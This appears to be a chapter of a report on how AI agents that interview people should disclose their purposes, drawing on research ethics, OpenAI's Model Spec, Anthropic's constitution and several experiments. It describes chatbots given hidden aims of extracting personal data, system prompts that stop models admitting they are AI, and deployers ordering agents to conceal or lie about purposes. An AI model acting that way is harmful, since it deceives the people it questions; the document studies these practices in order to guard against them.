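Ethics review is harder when an agent can change the study while running it. An agent that rewrites its questions after every interview may make dozens of changes before the board next meets. The board could instead approve limits in advance, such as which topics the agent may raise and what it may infer about people. It could also set the wording of the debriefing, because the agent might otherwise leave something out.

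### Testers, mystery shoppers and undercover police

Society accepts some concealment outside research. Fair housing groups in the United States send testers of different races to ask about the same flat, which none of them wants to rent. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue if an agent had falsely told her nothing was available. She did not intend to rent and may have expected a lie, but the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information. The main safeguard is that testers ask only for what the landlord owes to everyone. The landlord can also challenge the evidence if the case goes to court.

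Researchers test employers in a similar way. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer who knew about the test would have taken care to treat the applicants equally. Academic studies like this normally go through ethics review, and reading one more CV takes a recruiter very little time. The second safeguard would weaken if an AI agent sent thousands of applications or kept each recruiter on the phone for half an hour.

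Mystery shoppers pose as customers to check a company's service. Under good industry practice, the employer tells its staff beforehand that such visits may happen, without saying when. This resembles authorised deception, although employees aren't as free to refuse as research participants. When shoppers visit a competitor, its staff have had no warning, so the main protection for them is to keep the visit short and avoid reporting on individuals.

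Undercover police conceal much more, and the person they deceive may go to prison. In the UK, a senior officer must first decide that the operation is necessary and proportionate. That safeguard has failed badly at times. A public inquiry set up in 2015 has been examining officers who spent years inside political groups. Some of these officers had sexual relationships under false identities. American law relies more on the courts, where a defendant can argue that the police induced him to commit a crime he wasn't otherwise inclined to commit.

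In April 2025, Wired reported that American police departments near the Mexican border were paying the company Massive Blue for AI personas that talk to suspects online. The targets included suspected traffickers, but also political activists and student protesters. One Arizona county had a contract worth $360,000, and the personas had not led to any known arrests.

A court examines an undercover conversation only if it leads to a case. An AI persona could question hundreds of innocent people who never face charges and never learn that they were talking to the police. Prior authorisation therefore matters more for AI personas than for human officers, and it should cover whom a persona may approach as well as what it may say.

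### Whether a company's agent can claim the same exception

The Common Rule doesn't apply to most companies, so they don't need an exception from it. It generally covers federally supported research, and it defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Adding Ben's answers to a sales list is not research in this sense.

Even a company's real experiments can escape review. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's review board decided that the project was outside its responsibility because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal that published the results later issued an expression of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook did not have to follow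 the Common Rule.

Article 13 of the GDPR still requires a notice when the company collects the data, so an explanation at the end of the call would come too late. A company can argue that research ethics morally justifies its silence, but each of Ana's undisclosed uses fails at least one of the conditions.

Telling Ana that the supplier trains its speech model on recordings would hardly affect the training, so there is no methodological reason to hide it. Telling applicants about the pay survey would affect the results more, because some would skip the salary question. But skipping the question is a refusal, and the research exception exists to prevent distorted answers, not refusals.

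The employer may not hide the stress score until afterwards, even though it has the strongest case for secrecy because applicants who knew about it might try to sound calm. Ana could lose a job over the score, which is well beyond minimal risk, and explaining the test after rejecting her would not repair the damage. The employer would also have to let her withdraw the score, which would defeat the purpose of using it to choose whom to hire.

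Some concealment can be acceptable even when the aim is commercial, because Standard 8.07 recognises applied value and a company may learn something useful to its customers. Suppose Ben's provider wants to compare two ways of explaining a router reset. Both work, and neither affects his bill or how long he waits. The agent could say at the start, "We're testing part of this call, and I'll explain the test at the end. You can opt out now, or have the test data deleted afterwards." If Ben agrees, the provider has his permission to withhold the comparison until the end of the call.

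The provider should also have someone outside the product team review the test, with the power to refuse it. The provider's managers may believe that the test is harmless, but they benefit from the result and don't bear the risk. Companies can pay an outside board to review their tests, although a board that depends on their fees has an incentive to approve what they propose.

The right to withdraw does little good if the company has already used the answers. The provider must keep Ben's data out of any training set or sales list until the agent has explained the purpose and offered to delete the data, and Ben has had time to decide.

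## How an agent can be built to state its purposes

Ben's provider can promise to explain a hidden test at the end of a call, but the promise fails if someone later deletes that instruction from the system prompt. An agent will reliably tell respondents its purposes only if the companies behind it build it to do so. The developer of the underlying model trains it to follow certain rules, the deployer adds instructions, and other software controls which records the agent can open.

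### What OpenAI tells its models about honesty

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI published the latest version on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version groups the rules under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

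Each rule has one of five levels of authority, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report:

- Root rules hold in every conversation, whatever anyone instructs.
- System rules are for OpenAI alone to set.
- Developer rules can be changed by the company that builds on the model.
- User rules give way when a user clearly says so.
- Guidelines give way to context, even if nobody mentions them.

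In Ana's case, the "developer" is her employer or the supplier that built its agent.

In the latest version, honesty covers third parties as well as the user, and the model may not pursue a covert goal without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level". This could ban hidden pay surveys, depending on whose consent counts. If the employer puts the survey in the system prompt, the employer is acting as the developer, who outranks Ana and has knowingly approved the goal. On that reading, the rule stops the model from secretly working against the employer but lets the employer use the model against Ana. The Model Spec section "No other objectives", which OpenAI added in September 2025 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), has the same limit, because it keeps the model from adopting goals of its own and the survey is the employer's goal.

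The honesty rule is also a default that explicit developer instructions can override. In an earlier version of the *Model Spec*, from October 2025, OpenAI said it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition might protect Ben, who can change his internet provider, but it does little for Ana, who doesn't choose the software that interviews her.

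OpenAI also promises people who use its own products, such as ChatGPT, that they can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages other companies to offer the same but doesn't require it, partly because users can always go to OpenAI's products for a transparent experience. That alternative doesn't help Ana, who can't move her job interview to ChatGPT.

It matters whether OpenAI's rules treat the respondent as a user or a third party. OpenAI's definition of a user includes someone who talks to another company's application, such as a customer service chatbot, so Ana probably counts as one. But if Ben has a personal agent phone a shop to ask about routers, he is the user and the shop assistant is a third party with no authority to change the agent's behaviour. Extending honesty to third parties matters most for people like her.

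The latest version includes two further rules about people affected by a model's work. The first, 日本時事新聞 reports, is that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, an idea close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. Good recruiters don't normally collect pay data for resale, so this rule counts against the survey, but Newsroom America describes it as another default. The second rule requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow, but the permission doesn't seem to have to come from the people harmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root to user level, though he relays an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice.

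### If the deployer orders the agent to keep quiet

Ana's employer could handle the pay survey in its system prompt in several ways.

If the prompt doesn't mention the survey, the agent can't disclose it, and if Ana asks who will see her answers, the agent should say that it doesn't have the full list. 日本時事新聞 reports that the latest Model Spec forbids unsupported claims about what has been stored, deleted or forgotten. The rule appears in guidance on how a model uses context such as its memory of past conversations, so OpenAI may not have had phone recordings in mind. Still, a model that followed the rule wouldn't assure Ana that nobody keeps a recording of the call.

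Suppose instead that the prompt says, "Do not mention the pay survey." The agent would probably follow this explicit developer instruction and ask for Ana's old salary without explaining why. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec partly cover what it should say if she asks whether anyone else will receive her salary. They told the model to refuse openly when it couldn't reveal confidential instructions, and not to deny that such instructions existed. Answering "I can't discuss that" is much better than a false "no" because it gives Ana a reason to keep her salary to herself.

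The employer could also order the agent to lie by telling applicants that only the hiring team will see their answers. The honesty default alone might not prevent this, because developers can override it, but other rules might. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. McKay reports in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* that in February 2025 OpenAI also barred developers from making a model feign neutrality while secretly pushing an agenda. Mowshowitz finds that the latest version of the Model Spec puts more emphasis on root rules as a way to prevent violations of applicable law, and lying to applicants about who receives their data would break the GDPR.

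A model may not detect the problem during a call, though. If the prompt gives it the false answer without mentioning the survey, the model would repeat a lie with no sign that it was one. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

An instruction that the agent not state its purposes can be proper. For example, the employer may have emailed Ana a complete notice the day before, but the agent can't confirm that unless the deployer gives it a copy.

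OpenAI's usage policies also limit the deployer by contract. The October 2025 version prohibits customers from using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, or to infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on inferring emotions probably covers Ana's stress score, even in countries where the law allows it. A deployer that breaks the policies can lose access to the models. But the policies contain no general duty to state every purpose, and OpenAI may never discover a breach if respondents don't know enough to complain.

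Anthropic gives deployers less freedom in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. A deployer may restrict what Claude says but may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should refuse to help with clearly illegal actions against users, such as unauthorised data collection. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it doesn't represent, such as the other side in a negotiation. These rules would probably prohibit the lie to Ana, but it is less clear that they would prohibit silence about a legal survey she would object to.

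There is a reasonable case for letting deployers tell an agent not to disclose some purposes, because mystery shopping and approved research depend on it. As the Zurich experiment showed, a model can't check whether an ethics committee has approved a study. There is no such case for giving false answers in an ordinary job interview or support call. A sensible rule for developers would let a deployer keep a purpose confidential but never have the agent deny it. If the agent openly refused to state its purpose, the respondent could tell that it was withholding something.

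### Disclosure by design

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should follow a similar rule about their identity and plainly say they are AI whenever someone directly asks. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They want the rule built into the model because deployers can leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. They prefer it to regular reminders, which would spoil role-play for people who have chosen it.

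The proposal separates questions about identity from questions about role. The model must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but an AI that is teaching maths can say yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" The researchers also considered a standard phrase that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it partly because it would give less protection to people who hadn't heard of it.

To find out how often models already disclose, Gausen and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the identity question and combined them with 35 system prompts. They ran each combination ten times on six models, for 7,000 text cases per model. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, also accept speech, so the researchers had six synthetic voices ask every question, for 42,000 voice cases per model. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human graders largely agreed with it on a sample. Evasive replies counted as failures.

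When the system prompt simply asked for a helpful assistant, most models nearly always disclosed, although EVI did so much less often. The rate fell sharply once the prompt gave the model a persona:

- With a basic persona, such as a name and an age, disclosure fell from almost 100% to under 50% for most models in text.
- With an added instruction to stay in character, it fell further.
- With an explicit instruction not to disclose, it was below 1.5% for every model in text.

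The researchers then added a line requiring disclosure to the system prompt. When other instructions conflicted with that line, the disclosure rate still stayed below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

The result for basic personas is the most worrying for ordinary businesses. A company that calls its agent Jane to make it sound friendlier isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the persona may stop the agent from admitting that it is an AI. Anna AI, the agent in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, also had a name but disclosed at the outset that it was an AI.

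These percentages probably don't describe current models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers. The tests also used only single questions in English, whereas a real caller might ask ten minutes into a conversation.

Gausen and colleagues say that disclosure built into a model is the only mechanism that deployers can't remove by themselves, but in the paper's own tests a short instruction was enough to remove it. They treat this as a fault that developers can fix. They suggest rewarding honest answers about identity during training, writing the duty to disclose into the principles a model learns from, or training the model on attempts to suppress disclosure. They also suggest adding a filter that detects identity questions and blocks evasive replies. A filter is quick to update, but attackers may find ways around it.

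### What carries over from identity to purposes

Purposes differ between deployers, so a developer can't build them into a model the way it can build in the fact that the model is an AI. But it can train the model to handle questions about purposes properly, which means answering from a list the deployer supplies and saying "I don't know" when the list doesn't cover the question.

An agent's identity is distinct from its role. A deployer may give its agent a cheerful manner or an invented name, but the persona doesn't change who receives the recording. An agent called Jane should give the same answer about the pay survey as one with no name.

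Waiting for respondents to ask works much less well for purposes than for identity, because an odd-sounding voice may make someone suspect a machine but gives them no reason to suspect a pay survey. Gausen and colleagues accept that their rule can't directly help people who never think to ask. Nearly everyone could fail to ask about purposes, so the agent has to volunteer its important purposes and treat questions as a backup.

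Questions about purpose are also harder to recognise. Ana might ask "Why do you need to know that?", "Who's listening?" or "Is this just for the job?" The agent might answer "yes" to the last question as a pleasantry, but that answer is false if the survey exists.

A deployer can adapt the researchers' method to test for such mistakes. The deployer would give the agent a list of purposes, ask about each one in many wordings, with and without a persona, and grade the answers as clear, evasive or false. It should repeat the test with a purpose missing from the list. The correct answer is then "I don't know".

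If an agent gives no false answers in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a false answer, the error rate could therefore still be up to 1%. At a 1% error rate, if a company makes 100,000 calls and one respondent in ten asks about purposes, about 100 people would hear a false answer. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those real respondents ask, so a deployer should keep checking transcripts after launch.

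### Why loyalty to the client isn't enough

Another proposal borrows from the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must put a client's interests first. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues (2020) argued in *AI Loyalty* that AI systems that advise people should be loyal to them and open about conflicts of interest. If Ben asks his provider's agent which internet plan suits him, such a system would have to tell him that the provider had set it to favour expensive plans and that his answers were going to the sales team.

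The proposal fits Ana's interview poorly because the recruiter's client is the employer, and a perfectly loyal agent might hide the survey from her for the employer's benefit. Lawyers have long faced the same problem, and the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 bars them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to anyone, including the other side. A recruiting agent could likewise serve the employer while answering Ana truthfully. But the rule generally doesn't require lawyers to volunteer facts to an opponent, so it would not by itself make the agent mention the survey.

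The legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of "information fiduciaries" comes closer, because the duty arises from holding people's data. He proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe duties of care and loyalty to the people who entrust them with information. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when the company uses data in ways that harm its users. Ana's employer would have this conflict whenever it sold the survey.

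Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and may make matters worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. If an agent has a purpose that works against the respondent, dropping that purpose may protect her better than disclosing it.

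### Keeping purposes attached to the data

Suppose the agent truthfully tells Ana that the employer will use her answers only for hiring. The statement becomes false if an analyst copies her answers into the survey file a month later. Software can help prevent this by storing a purpose with each piece of data.

Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM described such a system in 2002 and called it a "Hippocratic database". The database records why the company collected each item. Anyone who wants data has to state a purpose, and the database returns only the items that match it. Ana's shift preferences would be labelled "hiring", so a query for the pay survey would not retrieve them. Her old salary would be labelled "pay survey" only if she had agreed. In 2024, Meta described a similar system that tracks labelled data through its software and can block uses that don't match the labels.

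Labels have several weaknesses. The company chooses them, so it can label data for a purpose it never mentioned to anyone. An analyst can also enter a false purpose with a query, although the record may later expose this. Conversations are a particular problem, because Ana might mention her old pay while describing her experience, and a label on the salary field doesn't cover a figure in the transcript. The company would have to restrict the whole transcript to hiring, or find and remove the figure before using the text for anything else. Labels also can't separate Ana's words from everyone else's once a supplier has trained a model on the recording.

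Labels also need someone to check them. In 2002 the W3C, the web's main standards body, published P3P, a format that let websites state their purposes in code that browsers could read. A browser could then warn people about uses such as telemarketing. Pedro Leon and colleagues (2010) examined the short P3P codes on 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176 of them. Many sites appeared to use the codes mainly to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. The W3C eventually declared the standard obsolete.

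The Model Context Protocol, a newer standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI models to outside tools and data. Its elicitation feature lets a connected tool request more information from the user. Under the November 2025 version, the request includes a message with the reason the tool needs the information, and the application should show which tool is making the request. The user can accept, decline or cancel. Tools may not use the ordinary form to request passwords and similar secrets.

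This is close to a technical rule on purpose disclosure, but it covers only the immediate reason for a request. "We need your previous salary to complete your profile" would satisfy it, even if the tool's owner also sold the figure. The protocol also can't force an application to behave well. In Ana's interview, the employer runs the application, and the agent can ask her a question aloud and pass on her answer without triggering any of the protocol's protections. A designer could still borrow the format and add a field for other uses, which the agent would have to read out before asking.

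### A procedure for deployers

A deployer could combine these methods as follows.

1. List the purposes. Before the first call, the deployer writes down every planned use of the answers, the recording and anything software infers from them. For each use, it notes who receives the data, how long they keep it, which questions serve it and what happens if the respondent refuses. It must ask the supplier for the same information, because the contract may allow uses that nobody in the hiring department has heard of.
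2. Test each purpose. Someone who doesn't benefit from it should check whether it is lawful, whether the conversation really needs it and whether it is material. The deployer should drop an unlawful purpose instead of disclosing it. California, for example, bars employers from asking applicants about their pay history, and EU countries had until June 2026 to introduce a similar ban.
3. State the material purposes before the first question that serves them. If a purpose affects the whole call, the agent states it in the opening. If it affects one question, the agent states it just before that question. The deployer should use fixed wording or a recorded message here, because a model that paraphrases may soften "sell" into "share".
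4. Answer truthfully when asked. The agent needs the full list, including purposes too minor for the opening. If the list doesn't cover a question, the agent says so and gives the respondent a person to contact. The system prompt must never tell it to deny a purpose.
5. Stop if a new purpose arises. The software should block any use that isn't on the list and alert a named person. It should also prevent the agent from passing the data to another agent that can do what it can't. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's latest version has a similar rule against getting round restrictions through delegation.

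A deployer that wants to hide a purpose can skip all of this. The supplier can make that harder by refusing to start calls until the deployer has filled in the list, and by keeping a record of what the agent told each respondent. The deployer could then no longer claim that it forgot to fill in the list, though it could still lie when filling it in.

Notices also lengthen the call, and some respondents will leave or skip questions. If a small employer has nobody independent to test its purposes, an outside adviser or a worker representative could do it.

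### Ana's opening script

Suppose Ana's job is in the UK, where employers may still ask about previous pay. Her employer, which we can call Dale Warehousing, works through the procedure with these results:

| Use of the call | Result of the test | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on her application | Necessary and expected | States it in the opening |
| Training the supplier's speech model | Not needed for hiring, and material to some applicants | Asks permission in the opening |
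| Pay survey | Not needed for hiring, and material to the salary question | Asks separately after the interview |
| Stress score | No evidence that it identifies better workers | Nothing, because Dale drops it |

The agent could begin the call like this:

> "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Dale Warehousing about your job application. I'll ask about your shifts and experience, which takes about ten minutes. A recruiter at Dale will read your answers and decide whether to invite you in. Acme Voice runs this service and records the call for the recruiter. Is that all right?"

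If Ana says no, the agent should stop recording and offer her a call with a person or a written application. If she says yes, it continues:

> "Acme would also like to train its speech software on the recording. Your application goes ahead either way, and I'll leave this off unless you say yes. May Acme use it?"

The two parts together take a little over half a minute. They leave out how long Dale keeps the recording and how Ana can complain, so the agent should send her the full notice by text or email. If she wasn't expecting the call, the agent should also offer to call back once she has had time to read the notice.

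The salary question comes after the interview, when Ana has nothing left to gain by being agreeable:

> "That's the end of the interview. Dale also runs a pay survey, which it sells to other employers without people's names. Would you like to tell me what you earned in your last job? The recruiter won't see your answer, or whether you gave one."

Some applicants will still worry that refusing could count against them. Dale could reduce that worry by sending the survey after it makes its hiring decision, though fewer people would probably reply.

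If Ana asks halfway through the interview whether her answers are just for the job, the agent shouldn't simply say yes. If she has agreed to the training, it could say, "They're for the job, and Acme will also train its software on the recording, as you agreed. At the end I'll ask one optional question for a pay survey."

Dale also has to make the agent's last promise true. The recording that goes to the recruiter must end before the salary question, and the survey answer must go into a separate file that the recruiter can't open. If Dale's software can't do this, the agent can't honestly read that line.

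## What people reveal when purposes are hidden or stated

Dale Warehousing may worry about how applicants will respond to its honest script. Some will refuse to let Acme train on their recordings, and others will skip the salary question or hang up. An employer that keeps quiet about its purposes avoids those refusals, but it may get less truthful answers and lose people's trust if they find out. Researchers have measured parts of this trade-off, although few experiments change only what people know about a purpose.

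### Chatbots built to collect personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots and gave most of them a hidden aim, which was to get personal information from the people who used them. The researchers combined three language models with four styles of instruction:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect anything.
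- The blunt chatbot openly asked for personal information in every exchange.
- The helpful chatbot dealt with the person's request and then asked for personal information.
- The sympathetic chatbot also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured people of confidentiality.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 502 people in the final sample talked to one randomly assigned chatbot about any topic they liked. At first they knew only that the study was about their experience of the conversation. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

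Software counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's own coding of 60 conversations. Participants also rated how risky and how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and reported whether they had given it false or incomplete information.

The ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal information. The blunt and helpful chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, perhaps because the blunt one often answered people's requests too. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than either, but significantly more than the ordinary one. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and were less likely to mention their health or income.

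Trust followed a different pattern. Participants trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and considered its questions just as relevant and justified. They trusted the blunt chatbot less than either, and one participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the blunt chatbot and a fifth of those with the helpful one. Nobody reported any discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic.

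Participants who talked to the blunt or helpful chatbot were also more likely to say they had given false information. To check such reports, the researchers compared some conversations with people's Prolific profiles. Of 41 people who said they had lied and whose details could be checked, 40 had lied. Thirty-three of them had talked to the blunt or helpful chatbot, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one.

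The low number for the ordinary chatbot means little, because it rarely asked for anything that people could lie about. Comparing the blunt and sympathetic chatbots is more informative, since they asked for personal information at similar rates. Many of the people who lied had already given Prolific the correct facts, so they were apparently reacting to the chatbot rather than hiding those facts from everyone.

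The sympathetic chatbot is more worrying for respondents than the blunt one, because sympathy can remove the wariness that blunt questions prompt without changing what happens to the data. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that people may disclose more to AI agents because they respond to them partly as they would to another person.

The sympathetic chatbot may also have succeeded partly because it assured people of confidentiality. This is kind, but it is also a claim about who will receive the information. Dale couldn't truthfully give that assurance about an answer it planned to sell.

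What a chatbot says about its memory can also affect how comfortable people feel. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot that presented itself as a companion with one that acted like a stranger in every conversation. People felt more comfortable confiding in the "stranger" when the first conversation was about emotions, but not when it was about facts. A company could exploit this by keeping every transcript while its agent acts like a stranger.

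Zhan and colleagues' experiment has several limits. The participants were paid, each had only one conversation, and some may have trusted the chatbot because a university ran it. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that are now old. The largest collected the most information, so newer models might collect even more, though the experiment can't confirm that. Most importantly, the researchers didn't tell any group beforehand what the chatbot was for. Their results show how the style of questioning affects people who don't know the chatbot's purpose, but not how knowing it would affect them.

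### Why a form collected less

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people an optional form before a promised chat, offering a more personalised experience in return for details such as their age, income and religion. Only 12 (24%) provided anything. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information. By contrast, more than 90% of people disclosed something to the most successful helpful and sympathetic chatbots.

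The conversations also produced more detail. One person who asked the sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up explaining that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother opposed the relationship. The most personal answer on the form was that someone loved their family and enjoyed reading.

The gap between the form and the chatbots can't be attributed to stating a purpose alone. Only the form stated one, and it was false, since the researchers never personalised anything. The form also showed people all the questions together and had a button to continue without answering, while a chatbot asks as it goes along and ignoring it can feel rude. Finally, the researchers recruited the form group separately and compared it only with the chatbots that had collected the most.

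The comparison is better evidence of how conversation itself affects what people reveal. An employer that replaces its application form with a phone agent will probably hear things that applicants would have left off the form, even if the agent asks the same questions. The employer therefore has more reason to explain what it does with the answers.

### Effects of saying that the caller is an AI

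Companies' fear of disclosure comes largely from an experiment on sales calls. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who were called by either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

Those chatbots followed highly structured scripts, and few people in 2019 had held a useful conversation with a machine. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller effect in an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the response rate to calls by about 11%. The drop may be smaller partly because a driver who answers a dispatcher risks less than a customer who buys something, so the two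 figures don't prove that people have become more accepting of chatbots.

An openly artificial interviewer can evidently keep job applicants' goodwill. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, everyone who spoke to Anna AI knew that it was artificial. Those applicants accepted job offers at about the same rate as people interviewed by humans and were almost equally willing to recommend the firm. They found the conversation less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6%). In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The experiment had no group that spoke to an AI without knowing it, so it can't show how much the disclosure itself mattered.

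### Effects of saying what the AI is trying to do

An experiment on political persuasion offers the clearest comparison between identity disclosure and purpose disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that tried to change their minds without saying so. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, but the notice varied. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

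On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label, which is practically the same. When they also saw the instructions, they moved only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because participants could already tell that they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% later said that they had talked to one. Participants who saw the instructions learned something that was harder to work out, and they argued back more and considered the conversation more manipulative.

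They also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The label alone did not have these effects. But the notice revealed both the campaign's goal and that the campaign wanted the chatbot to hide it, which people might resent whatever the goal was. The experiment can't separate the two effects. A company that states an ordinary sales purpose, with no plan to conceal it, might lose less goodwill, and so have less reason to keep its purpose secret than these results suggest.

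This experiment measured changes in opinion, not what people revealed about themselves. It is also weak evidence on whether a notice drives people away, because everyone had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. After that they could stop, and those who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen nothing (3.4 versus 3).

Disclosing an interest doesn't always weaken an AI's influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

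The two notices may have worked differently because one was more specific. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew exactly what the chatbot would argue for. Someone who hears that a bank has an interest still has to work out which fund it wants her to buy and how much to distrust the advice. If this explanation is right, Ben's provider should have its agent say "I'm set up to recommend our more expensive plans" rather than just that the provider "may benefit" from his choice. But the experiments involved very different decisions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

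### Whether naming a purpose puts people off

In an experiment published in 1978, Eleanor Singer had interviewers give some Americans a vague introduction to a survey and others a more detailed one that mentioned its sensitive topics. The extra detail made no significant difference to how many people took part. Asking people to sign a consent form reduced participation, while promising confidentiality made them more willing to answer sensitive questions. The experiment varied what people knew about the survey's content more than its purpose, but it offers little support for the idea that fuller explanations discourage people from taking part.

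Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 scenarios each in which someone shared their conversations with an outside organisation. The purposes included training AI models, personalising advertising and studying the risks of AI.

Neither the purpose nor the recipient had a detectable effect on how appropriate people found the sharing. People cared whether they had given informed consent, whether the conversations were anonymous and whether someone had removed identifying details.

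This seems to conflict with Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which the recipient matters a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing regardless of the purpose. Also, people had talked to ChatGPT to get answers for themselves, so every purpose in the scenarios was secondary, and the experiment compared these further uses only with one another, not with the original use. People may care less about which further use a company plans than about whether it asked them first. That would support Dale's decision to ask permission for training instead of just announcing it.

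These were opinions about imaginary cases, and people don't always act on such opinions. In the same survey, 82% rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) also relied on scenarios. Its 240 participants were no more willing to share data with a fully transparent AI system than with an opaque one. General trust in AI made people more willing. The study varied how visible the processing was, but not what the data was for.

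People can also accept a purpose but object to some of the terms. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 205 Swiss residents talked to a chatbot and decided whether to donate the conversation to open-source AI development. Some saw a label describing the data's use, and some had a dashboard for setting conditions. Nearly everyone was willing to donate, which left little room for either tool to change the decision. But people with the dashboard used it to limit the purposes, storage and retention of their data.

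A public AI project probably seems more deserving than a company that supplies phone agents, and many participants didn't consider their anonymised questions personal, so Acme shouldn't expect nearly every applicant to agree. It could still gain from offering narrower choices, because someone who refuses permanent storage might accept storage for six months.

### Applicants who know that software is judging them

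Employers have better evidence for their fear that people will change their answers if they know how an interview is assessed. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but fail with a human one.

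This is weak support for keeping the AI secret, because participants were told only that an AI would assess them, not what it was looking for, and they guessed that AI values logic over feeling. When people were asked to consider why that guess might be wrong, they presented themselves about as they would to a human. Telling people that a human would make the final decision also reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

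Secrecy doesn't stop people from guessing either. The researchers surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a hiring company's game-based test without being told who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), by the same researchers, recommends "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates.

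That advice works best for skills that are hard to fake, because applicants who are told that software scores warmth would probably try to appear warm instead of logical.

### Whether people take in a notice

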